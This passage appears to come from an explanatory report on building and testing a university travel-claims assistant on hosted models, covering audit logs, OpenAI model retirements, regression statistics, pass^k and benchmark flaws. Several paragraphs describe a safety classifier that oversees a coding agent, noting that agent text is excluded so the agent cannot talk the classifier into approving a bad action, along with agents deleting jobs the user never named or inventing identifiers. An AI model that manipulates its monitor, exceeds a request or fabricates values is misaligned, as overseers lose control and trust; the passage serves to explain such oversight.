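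An explanation from the model is less helpful. The review of medical education concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong advice. The manager's page should therefore show the receipt, the amount from the receipt record, the rule that requires approval, and the lecturer's other claims for the same dates. If the page also includes a summary by the model, the manager should be able to open the record behind each statement.

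### The load from 200 claims a day

Suppose a large university receives 200 travel claims a day, 15 per cent of them are above £500, and a proper review takes two minutes. The daily load is

minutes = claims × share reviewed × minutes per review

At two minutes per claim, reviewing all 200 claims takes 6 hours 40 minutes. If only claims above £500 are reviewed, and 15 per cent are above that limit, there are 30 claims to review, which takes one hour. If 30 per cent were above the limit, there would be 60 claims to review, which would take two hours.

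The shorter queue leaves out most of the faulty claims. Suppose 2 per cent of claims have a fault that code cannot detect, such as a private dinner on a genuine receipt, and that these faults are equally common in small and large claims. On average, four faulty claims then arrive each day, but only 0.6 of them are above £500. A manager who reviewed all 200 claims and caught 15 per cent of the faults would also stop 0.6 a day. Someone who reviewed only the large claims would have to catch every fault to match that, but would save more money per fault and take about a seventh of the time.

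The university can also have reviewers check a random sample of ten small claims a day, which takes another 20 minutes. This would find only about one faulty claim a week, too few to prevent most faulty payments, but over several months the finance office could estimate how common such faults are. The office can also test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a claim with a known fault and blocking its payment in code.

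### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Suppose an auditor asks six months later why the university paid the £640 claim. Running the assistant again would not answer this, because the model may produce a different output and the policy may have changed. The wrapper has to save the relevant facts at the time:

| Record | What to save for the £640 claim | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
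| Model version | The dated snapshot or, if there is none, the model's name and the date | Whether a model change preceded the error |
| Instructions | The version in force | Whether the assistant had the current rule |
| Retrieved text | The passages on hotels and their file versions | Whether a wrong limit came from the search or the model |
| Tool calls | Operation, arguments, result and time | What the model requested and received |
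| Rule results | The rule's version, its inputs and its answer | Why the code allowed or refused the claim |
| Approval | The manager, the time and the details shown | Who accepted which claim |
| Reply | The text the lecturer received | Whether the assistant reported the result correctly |

Every log entry needs the claim number or another shared identifier so that people can connect a conversation with a payment. The programs that write the log should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Because the entries contain personal information, the university has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

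### What builders and administrators can see

A developer who uses an API can save all of these records, because every input and output passes through the developer's code. The builder of a custom GPT can save only some of them, because OpenAI does not let builders view users' conversations. The log of submitClaim contains the arguments, the rule results and the approval, but not the passages that ChatGPT retrieved or the reply to the lecturer. If the assistant gives a lecturer the wrong hotel limit without calling a function and the lecturer complains, the builder has no record of the exchange.

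Administrators can see more than builders can. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, conversations with GPTs are available through the Compliance Platform, a service that exports workspace records for audits and investigations. Workspace analytics also show how much people use GPTs. A builder investigating a complaint therefore has to ask an administrator or the lecturer for a copy of the conversation.

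OpenAI's security overview of April 2026 describes more detailed records for workspace agents. Administrators can obtain every agent's full configuration, a log of every change to it and a trace of every run. The exported logs include the agent's messages, its requests to connected apps, its use of skills and its changes to memory. They arrive as files that nobody can alter, and 99 per cent of events appear within 30 minutes. The same event may arrive more than once, so the university's software has to remove duplicates by event number before counting events.

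Builders can see an agent's version history and figures for its runs and users. When a program starts an agent through the API, OpenAI's reply confirms only that the run is in a queue and includes no run number. The program also cannot retrieve the agent's response through the API. If the expenses page started an agent this way, it could not use the reply to match the run to a claim.

### Why a model's explanation is not a record

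A lecturer or an auditor can also ask the assistant why it did something, but the answer is newly generated text. Suppose submitClaim returned "refused: no receipt" and the lecturer later asks what went wrong. If the refusal is no longer in the input, the model may reply that the manager declined the claim, which is a common and plausible reason. Even if the refusal is still there, the returned text is the only information the model has about what happened inside the function.

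The same applies to explanations that a model gives before it acts. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tool results. Anthropic left out the agent's text so that it could not lead the classifier to allow a bad action, for example through a claim that the user had already approved it. Including the agent's text and the tool results also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

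Because of this choice, when an agent deletes job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a search result or made it up. The university's log should therefore include the tool results, so that an investigator can check where each argument came from. The log can also keep the model's explanations, recorded as model output and stored separately from the entries that the functions wrote.

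## When the hosted model or platform changes

A wrapper can start to behave differently even if nobody in the organisation edits it. The provider may replace the model, change which earlier messages and results the product includes in the model's input, or withdraw a feature that the wrapper depends on. Such changes are frequent: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list three model rollouts within four weeks of 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6 on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 16 October, OpenAI also announced the end of administrator-managed sync connectors and referred workspaces to its apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams.

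### Snapshots and automatic replacement

Developers who use OpenAI's API can choose when to change models by requesting a dated snapshot, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI uses that version for every call until the snapshot is retired. If developers request an undated name instead, OpenAI can point that name to a newer snapshot.

As of early August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods if a model raises safety or compliance concerns. In some cases, customers can arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

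Six months' notice is enough time to test a replacement, but OpenAI may change its recommendation during that time. On 11 June 2026 it announced that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December, and in early August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By 1 December it was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for developers. A university that tested the recommended model in August would have had a different recommendation ten days before the shutdown.

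After OpenAI shuts down a model, requests that use its name return an error, because OpenAI doesn't redirect them to another model. Changing the name in the code may not be enough. TecAdmin points out that GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't accept the "minimal" reasoning setting that GPT-5 did, and that tool calls on Terra work only through the Responses API. Terra is the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, but it costs $1.00 per million input tokens instead of $0.25, and $5.00 per million output tokens instead of $2.00.

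A fine-tuned model stops working on the same day as its base model. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI plans to stop its remaining self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. A customer who loses a fine-tuned model after that date will not be able to train a replacement through this service.

When OpenAI retires the model behind a custom GPT, ChatGPT substitutes a similar one and the GPT keeps running. For example, when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, it moved the custom GPTs using that model to the closest version of GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and generally intends to retire models two generations back.

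Automatic replacement spares staff an interruption, but nothing prompts the builder to test the new model. For travel claims, it is safer for the API to reject the request, because staff can then wait or go to the finance office until a programmer updates the model's name. If ChatGPT instead substitutes a model that is slightly more likely to misread amounts, claims keep arriving, and the finance office may not notice the errors for weeks.

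### Actions after the GPT-5.6 rollout

Even when a snapshot fixes the model, the product around it can change. In July 2026, developers on OpenAI's forum reported that their custom GPTs could no longer use data from an earlier Action call. One of them, who runs a learning coach called SkillPilot, built a small test GPT to isolate the fault and described it in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*. The test GPT uses no login, database or learner data, so these cannot have caused the failure.

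In the test, a user sends the command RUN_RETAIN. The GPT calls an Action, receives a new code and replies RETAIN_READY. The user then sends RECALL_RETAIN in the same chat. The GPT should repeat the code without calling the Action again, but it replied RETAIN_MISSING.

The developer ran three other checks, and all passed. The GPT could read fresh values from an Action's result within the same turn. It could also pass a complete result to a second Action in that turn, and the server received the values intact. A request sent to the server without ChatGPT also worked. The failure appeared only after the user's next message.

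On 15 July the developer repeated the test with eight settings for the GPT's recommended model. Seven failed, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and o3, which are all older than GPT-5.6. Only GPT-5.3 Instant passed, although ChatGPT labelled the conversation "Legacy 5.4, Instant". The developer recalled that the workflow had generally worked with any of these settings before the rollout. If that is right, the new model can't be the whole explanation, and a change in how ChatGPT carries results from one turn to the next fits the evidence better. By that evening, the version numbers had disappeared from the menu, so builders could no longer tell which entry had worked.

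The developer then compared browser and server records for one failing run. ChatGPT had called the Action once, the server had sent a complete reply of 128 bytes, and about four seconds later the GPT had finished its RETAIN_READY message. The second message, in the same conversation, triggered no call. These records place the fault inside OpenAI's systems, but they cannot show whether ChatGPT discarded the result or kept it but left it out of the model's next input.

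Another user suspected an error message about full browser storage. The developer traced it to a list of 2,345 connectors that ChatGPT was trying to save in the browser. The list contained no Action results, so the developer concluded that the storage error was probably a separate fault.

For comparison, the developer built an app with two tools that used MCP, the standard that plugins use for outside tools. The first tool returned a set of values that never appeared in the visible conversation. On the next turn, ChatGPT passed the same values to the second tool, which confirmed that they were correct. This suggests that the fault was specific to Actions, although the comparison covers only short conversations in a developer mode.

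*My custom GPT's can't retrieve / remember any external data* describes a similar failure the day after GPT-5.6 arrived. The user's server received every request, and the GPT could count the words in the data it fetched, but it then replied that it had no access to the data. The GPTs failed on the web and still worked in the Android app. They also worked when the user made the model "think", but in the SkillPilot test every Thinking setting failed and one Instant setting passed, so a builder could not rely on either workaround.

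The same person seems to have written in both threads, so the threads may describe only two developers' experiences. The server records are good evidence that the fault occurred, but nobody has published figures on how common it was. The SkillPilot developer warned that the timing did not prove GPT-5.6 was the cause.

As of early August, OpenAI had not said in the thread whether the behaviour was intended. In the separate thread on sign-in problems, OpenAI had said only that it was investigating similar symptoms. The SkillPilot developer had opened a support ticket but was already planning to move from Actions to MCP.

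The travel-claims assistant would have the same problem if planClaim returned a claim number in one turn and the lecturer wrote "go ahead" in the next. If the model no longer had the number, it might prompt the lecturer for it or output a made-up one. The university can rely less on ChatGPT's handling of earlier results by adding an operation that lists the logged-in lecturer's open claims. The model can then fetch the number again, and the university's database still holds the state of each claim.

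### Products that OpenAI is withdrawing

A provider can also remove the product that a wrapper runs on. The dates for the first four products below come from OpenAI's list as of early August 2026, before any of the four had shut down. The custom GPT dates come from OpenAI's help pages as of late October.

| Product | Announced | Planned end | Exceptions and replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API, an interface for building assistants | August 2025 | 26 August 2026 | Responses API and Conversations API |
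| Agent Builder, a visual editor for agent workflows | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Agents SDK or workspace agents; the related product ChatKit stays |
| Reusable prompts, stored on OpenAI's platform | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Developers move the text into their own code |
| Evals platform, a service for testing model outputs | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026; read-only from 31 October | Promptfoo, a separate testing tool |
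| Custom GPTs | 11 September 2026, in the Enterprise release notes | 11 December 2026 | Plugins; 11 February 2027 for FedRAMP workspaces (a US government security programme) and approved deferrals |

Developers had a year to leave the Assistants API and almost six months to leave the next three products. Enterprise customers had three months between the publication of the plan in the release notes and the retirement of their custom GPTs. Migration was planned to start on 22 September. OpenAI told universities on its Edu plan to follow the notices in their own workspaces, so the dates for universities may differ.

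OpenAI has asked developers to rebuild their work before. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* (2023) describes an OpenAI email asking developers to turn an earlier kind of ChatGPT plugin, launched in March 2023, into GPTs. Some objected because those plugins offered more functions than GPTs. OpenAI now wants GPT builders to move to a different product, also called plugins. An organisation that followed every request would have built its connection to ChatGPT three times in less than four years, but it could have kept the same underlying function each time.

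### Moving a custom GPT to a plugin

As of 1 December 2026, the retirement date had not arrived. A November notice to users still gave it as 11 December, according to enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), a Peruvian news report. The notice said that migration could transfer a GPT's instructions and files, but it warned that the plugin might work differently and advised creators to test it with their usual tasks. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026), an Italian account, adds that sample prompts and old conversations may not transfer.

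For the travel-claims GPT, the parts would fare as follows:

| Part | After migration |
|---|---|
| Instructions | They become a skill, which needs testing |
| Travel policy file | It can transfer |
| Sample prompts | They may not transfer |
| Old conversations | Staff can still read them, but they may not move to the plugin |
| Actions for planClaim and submitClaim | The university will often have to rebuild the connection |
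| Staff's access | The creator has to share the plugin again |
| Code and data behind the Actions | They stay as they are |

A programmer can rebuild the connection by writing an MCP server that offers planClaim and submitClaim as tools and passes each call to the existing functions. The sign-in and confirmation settings need checking because the university configured them for the Action. The programmer should also test that one lecturer cannot submit another's claim through the new connection.

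Users can also lose access in the move. According to enlinea.pe, a creator can submit the plugin to OpenAI for the public directory or download it as a ZIP file and send it to colleagues to upload. The directory doesn't accept every submission. Users of someone else's GPT have to either wait for its creator to offer a replacement or set up their own project, which keeps chats, instructions and files together in ChatGPT.

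A GPT's retirement can also affect people outside the organisation that made it. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that a public GPT follows the schedule of the workspace where its creator made it, even for users with personal accounts. Access to the GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. A thread about access after migration in the builders' section of OpenAI's forum had 112 replies by 18 November, which suggests considerable concern but does not show how many people lost access.

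In a managed workspace, a GPT's creator or an administrator can migrate it, but OpenAI allows only a workspace owner to retrieve the full list of GPTs for bulk migration. A university should ask for this list early, because staff may depend on GPTs whose creators have left. It should also finish any edits before migrating, because the original GPT then becomes read-only, though it remains usable until its retirement date. A later correction to the travel policy, for example, would reach only people who had switched to the plugin.

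How a published plugin is updated depends on whether the change is to the MCP server or to a skill. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* states that ChatGPT picks up server changes automatically and that eligible ones go live after automated checks. A change to a skill requires a new ZIP file. If the university raises its approval limit from £500 to £600, it can change the number in the function at once, but a skill that mentions £500 will be wrong until someone uploads a new version. This is another reason for planClaim to return the current limit.

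### Reasons for retiring old models

OpenAI retires old models partly to free computing capacity for newer ones. When it announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it also said that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. OpenAI had previously withdrawn the model when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, but brought it back after users complained that they needed more time or preferred its style.

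OpenAI describes its newer models as safer and more capable. The tests of conflicting instructions discussed earlier also point to a general improvement since 2024, although they used different tasks. A university that stayed on a 2024 model to avoid change would keep that model's weaknesses.

But a newer model can be better on average and still be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2 when Waibl and colleagues used them as judges. TechRadar quotes users who think GPT-5.6 is better than its successors for writing or computer security research. These are individual opinions, but the users could be right about their own work even if the newer models score higher overall.

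A provider has the strongest case for withdrawing a model quickly when the model has a serious security fault, because the fault also puts customers at risk. If the provider mainly wants to free computing capacity, customers can reasonably expect enough notice to test a replacement. OpenAI's six-month notice period for API models meets this need fairly well. ChatGPT's automatic substitution meets it less well, because the builder of a custom GPT cannot keep the old model while testing the new one. An organisation that needs the same model for many years would have to run an open model on its own computers and find and fix the model's faults itself.

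### Regression testing

A regression test runs the same cases on the old and new versions of a system and compares the results. For travel claims, the cases should include ordinary claims, missing receipts, amounts above £500 and a lecturer who corrects an amount halfway through. Each case needs an expected result, such as "no claim filed", that a program can check in the function's log or the claims database. The university should run these tests on a copy of the finance system, so that a wrong function call doesn't lead to a payment.

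Some test cases must span several messages. In the SkillPilot tests, the GPT passed both single-turn checks, so single-message cases alone would have missed the fault.

A few runs are enough to find a fault that occurs every time, but small declines are much harder to detect. Suppose the old model handles 98 per cent of claims correctly and the new one 95 per cent. With 200 claims a day, the number of mishandled claims would rise from four to ten. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

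n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the test would show a difference 5 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real decline of this size four times out of five. With 0.98 and 0.95, the formula gives 585 runs, and a slightly more exact formula gives 588. The university therefore needs about 590 runs per version, or 1,180 in total. With 100 runs per version, the test would detect the decline about one time in five at best.

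| Change in success rate | Approximate runs per version |
|---|---|
| 98% to 95% | 590 |
| 98% to 80% | 46 |

The university can reduce the number of test cases it needs by running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results case by case. About 260 cases are enough in the most favourable situation, where the new version fails on every case the old one failed on and on some others. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the university still needs about 590.

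These calculations assume independent runs. Running ten claims 59 times each would also give 590 results, but the results would describe only those ten claims. Past claims are a better source of test cases, if the university removes personal details and adds rare cases the sample might miss. The university should also choose its main measure in advance. If it tests 20 separate rules at the 5 per cent level, it should expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed.

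Developers using the API can run both snapshots during the notice period. They can then send a tenth of real claims to the new model. At 20 claims a day, it would handle 590 in about a month. The permission rules limit the harm during this trial because submitClaim rejects invalid claims from either model.

The builder of a custom GPT has fewer options. The GPT works only inside ChatGPT, so someone has to enter the test messages there, and the old model may disappear before the comparison starts. The builder can still detect a large decline by saving thirty cases with the old model's results and repeating them after every announced model change. The builder can also run one two-message case every morning to catch changes that OpenAI doesn't announce.

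Test cases should not depend on the provider. The products OpenAI is withdrawing include its testing service, the Evals platform, so a university that kept its cases only there would have to export them just when it needed them to test new models. Ordinary files containing the messages, the expected results and the date of each run will work with any testing program.

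## Measuring reliability across steps and repeated runs

A new model can match the old one in a regression test even if both are too unreliable for 200 claims a day. To find out whether the new model is reliable enough, the university needs to know how often the system processes a whole claim correctly, not just one step of it, and whether it would do so again on the same claim. The university also needs to run enough trials to trust the results.

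### How errors add up over five steps

Suppose the model has five things to do for each claim: understand the request, call planClaim with the right values, interpret the result, call submitClaim, and report the outcome to the lecturer. If it gets each of them right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About 19 of the 200 daily claims therefore go wrong at some step, but a tester who checked only one step would find about four errors in 200.

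Code can reduce this number by detecting an error and repeating the step. If *p* is the success rate of a step, and code detects a share *d* of its errors and retries once, the success rate becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) × d × p

| Share of errors that code detects | Success per step | Success over five steps | Faulty claims out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90.4% | 19 |
| Half | 98.98% | 95.0% | 10 |
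| All | 99.96% | 99.8% | 0.4 |

Most of the benefit depends on detecting errors. Code can easily detect a missing receipt number or a call with the wrong layout, but it will usually miss a reply that gives the wrong hotel limit. Detection helps even when the retry fails, because the wrapper can then pass the claim to the finance office, which takes staff time but avoids a wrong payment. Retrying is safe only if the step is idempotent, as submitClaim is once it uses a key.

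The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but the model may misread a blurred receipt both times. Retries cannot fix errors with a lasting cause like this. If half of all errors are of this kind, about ten claims a day will still fail even if code detects every error.

Shared causes have the opposite effect across steps. If the same 2 per cent of claims go wrong at all five steps, for example because their descriptions are confusing, then 98 per cent of claims succeed overall. If no claim goes wrong at more than one step, 90 per cent succeed. The true figure must lie between these two, so between 4 and 20 claims a day are faulty. Multiplying the five success rates gives a result close to the lower figure of 90 per cent.

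Faults in different claims can also share a cause. An average of 19 faulty claims a day could mean 19 every day, or none for nine days and nearly 200 on the tenth, when the search starts to return last year's policy. The finance office can plan staff time for a steady 19 a day, but a sudden surge requires an alarm that stops the assistant when refusals or complaints jump.

### Repeating the same task: pass^k

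Most published scores are averages over many tasks, which don't reveal whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. The measure pass^k does. It is the probability that a system completes the same task correctly in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the system completes task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, then

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

If an assistant completes each kind of claim 90 per cent of the time, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. A second assistant might always succeed on half the kinds of claim and succeed 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90 per cent, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 58 per cent.

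For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, and highest when the system always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. With an average of 90 per cent, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43 to 90 per cent. The university would prefer a high value, because failures that always affect the same kinds of claim are easier to find. It could send those claims to a person and let the assistant handle the rest.

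The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits work such as writing code, where a program can test each attempt and keep one that passes. It is misleading for payments because the assistant that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a pass@8 of almost exactly 100 per cent.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes *c*. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

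C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a claim succeeds in seven of eight runs, 35 of the 70 ways to choose four runs exclude the failed one, so the estimate of pass^4 is 50 per cent.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests of agents for reporting success rates from single runs under ideal conditions. It uses repeated runs and adds reworded requests and deliberate faults. Some leaderboards have also changed how they rank agents. CAR-bench, for example, ranks them by pass^3 and shows the single-run average only for comparison.

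### How much a run of successes proves

The limit given earlier, a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent after 300 claims without an error, comes from a short calculation. At a failure rate of *q*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *q* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.0099

A failure rate above 1 per cent would produce 300 successes in a row less than one time in twenty. For n runs without an error, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so testers need about 3,000 error-free runs to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. A single error in 300 runs raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

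The university can use this to plan a trial. If it can accept one faulty claim a day out of 200, it needs an overall success rate of 99.5 per cent, or about 99.9 per cent at each of five independent steps. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 0.5 per cent of the time, the assistant must complete about 600 runs without a failure. As in a regression test, the runs have to be independent and resemble real claims.

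This kind of trial works well for an assistant with modest reliability requirements, but not for detecting rare, expensive errors. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs. The receipt check in submitClaim needs no such trial, because a programmer can inspect it and test all its cases.

### Why identical requests produce different replies

The electricity-grid assistant described earlier gave varying outputs at temperature zero, even though software at that setting always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same reply to the same request. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause of this variation and measured its effect.

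The experimenters sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They received 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

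To save time, a provider's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of the probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after that token may then differ. Customers cannot control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the server.

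When the experimenters rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the server's time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent with the same approach in another server program.

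Customers of a hosted model can get this consistency only if the provider offers it. Identical outputs can still be wrong, since a model that misreads a receipt would misread it the same way every time. Two lecturers will describe the same hotel stay in different words, so their requests are different inputs. The consistency would mainly help programmers, who could reproduce an error exactly while looking for its cause.

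### Tests with simulated customers

A conversation can reach the right result in many ways, so testers can't just compare it with a reference answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) instead grades the agent by the final state of a company's database. A language model plays a customer with a particular request, and the agent receives a written policy and tools for changing the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the records match the state they should be in, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it apologises politely.

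The first version of τ-bench covered an airline and a shop. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25 per cent. These figures are now out of date, but most of the later tests use the same method. Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, released τ²-bench in June 2025. The new version includes technical support for a phone company, where the simulated customer must also carry out some of the steps.

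Tasks in these early versions were short. A correct solution needed 3.0 tool calls on average in τ-bench and 3.2 in τ²-bench, according to *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026). The banking test that Sierra added in March 2026 needs 9.5 on average and up to 33. Its 97 tasks, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), require an agent to find the bank's rules in 698 documents. Some documents also name tools that the agent doesn't have at the start, and the agent can't carry out operations that need those tools unless it finds the documents.

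In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet wants to freeze a bank card. The rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. The simulated customer can also change the situation. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's cards, the task may have the customer then find one in a jacket pocket.

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort had the best success rate in the original tests, at 25.5 per cent. The highest pass^4 (the share of tasks solved in all four attempts) for any combination of model and search method was 13.4 per cent. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent with a 25.5 per cent success rate would have a pass^4 of only 0.4 per cent. The agents were therefore fairly dependable on a few tasks and failed most of the others.

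Scores have since doubled. As of 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. Each of the 97 tasks is worth about a percentage point, so less than one task separates first and third place. Artificial Analysis ran the test independently and doesn't name the search method on its results page, so a different wrapper may account for part of the rise. The average also doesn't show how reliable a model is across repeated runs, since a score of 51.3 per cent is compatible with a pass^4 anywhere from 7 to 51 per cent.

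Agents make more errors by voice than by text. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that text agents with reasoning completed about 85 per cent of a set of customer-service tasks, while voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent with clear audio and 26 to 38 per cent with noise, accents and interruptions. The voice agents often misheard a letter in a name or email address and so could not confirm who was calling. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice score had risen to 67 per cent by April 2026. A university that wants to take claims by telephone should let staff log in without spelling out their names.

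### Errors in the tests themselves

An agent can score low because the test itself is flawed. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from Princeton's HAL project for evaluating agents, leaves out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some of these tasks had wrong answer keys, and others had keys that broke the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Others were ambiguous or involved dates that had already passed.

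Princeton HAL's results pages show GPT-5.2 (xhigh) completing 51.6 per cent of runs across all 50 tasks, and 67.7 per cent across the 26 that remain when tasks with errors are removed. These figures imply a completion rate of only about 34 per cent on the 24 tasks with errors, where a correct agent might have had to break the policy to pass.

Sierra corrected many tasks for the 2026 release, using audits by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others. Some faults were harder to find because they affected only part of the score. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The agent cancelled the right reservations and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. It failed because the answer key required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

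The opposite error is to pass an agent that did something wrong. *Veritas* (2026) tested the scoring program in τ²-bench by giving it near-misses, sequences of actions that differ slightly from the correct solution. The program caught 53 per cent of a task's near-misses on average. On 24 airline tasks, the correct solution makes no change to the database, so the program could pass an agent that did nothing except say hello.

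The university's own tests could easily have the same weakness. If the expected result for a claim without a receipt is "no claim filed", an assistant that never files anything will pass. The tests should also check that the lecturer received the right explanation, and include enough valid claims to expose an assistant that does too little.

Checking every failure by hand takes time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compared human reviews of the airline tasks with reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the models received the conversation, the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the test was at fault. A university could use a model this way to flag suspicious test cases, and someone in the finance office could then decide which to correct.

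### Tests of office work

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on customer records and sales work, with tasks that experts checked. That year's leading models completed about 58 per cent of tasks when they received all the information in one message, but only about 35 per cent when they had to obtain it over several turns. They did best on defined workflows, where the strongest agents completed more than 83 per cent of single-message tasks. This is encouraging for travel claims, which follow a fixed procedure, although lecturers often leave out details.

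Newer tests of office work use several kinds of score that are not interchangeable. According to Artificial Analysis, EnterpriseOps-Gym covers workflows in eight areas of business and checks the final state of the databases, as τ-bench does. AutomationBench measures the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a rule. An agent that completes four of the five objectives in every task would score 80 per cent on such a measure without finishing any task. With a travel claim, for example, it might do everything except make the payment.

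GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations. Judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and the results determine an Elo rating, a relative score that is higher for models whose work wins more often. The rating doesn't measure how likely a spreadsheet is to be correct, since the better of two spreadsheets may still contain an error. Harvey's test of legal work is stricter about errors and gives no credit to a document that contains a serious invented claim, even if it meets every other requirement.

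An organisation choosing a model to handle claims can learn most from tests that check the final records and require the whole task to be right. Comparative ratings are more useful for work that someone will read and correct anyway, such as a draft report.

### The same model in different wrappers

Most leaderboards vary the model and keep the wrapper roughly constant, but the wrapper is the part a customer of a hosted model can change. The clearest evidence of the wrapper's effect comes from experiments that keep the model the same, such as the travel-planning test described earlier, in which a fixed workflow did better than a step-by-step agent.

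In the banking test, Shi and colleagues also compared wrappers by giving the same models different ways to search the documents. With a terminal, a model can list files, open them and search for exact words. Strong reasoning models can do better this way than with a search by similarity of meaning, but it usually takes many more searches and tool calls. Sierra also reports much faster replies with the similarity search. For a lecturer waiting in a chat, a small improvement may not justify the longer wait.

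Better searching has a limited effect. When the researchers put all the necessary documents directly into the model's input, the best score was 39.7 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.5. This is not exactly comparable with the earlier 25.5 per cent, which a different model achieved. But even with perfect retrieval, the best agent of early 2026 failed about three tasks in five, so most of its errors came from applying the rules or carrying out the steps.

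*CRMArena-Pro* changed the agents' instructions. Agents seldom protected confidential information unless the prompt specifically addressed it. Adding such a prompt made them more careful but often lowered the share of tasks they completed. Agents with the prompt would therefore often have scored worse on a test that measured only completed tasks.

A wrapper can also raise a score without making the system more reliable. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed every result for one wrapper from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because some of the worked examples in the model's input were tasks from the test. Any organisation that adds past failures to its instructions should keep a separate set of claims for the final measurement.

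### Whether reliability has risen with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models were tested on the 26 clean airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Within each test, all models ran in the same wrapper, which was a simple tool-calling loop for the airline tasks and a ReAct-style agent for GAIA.

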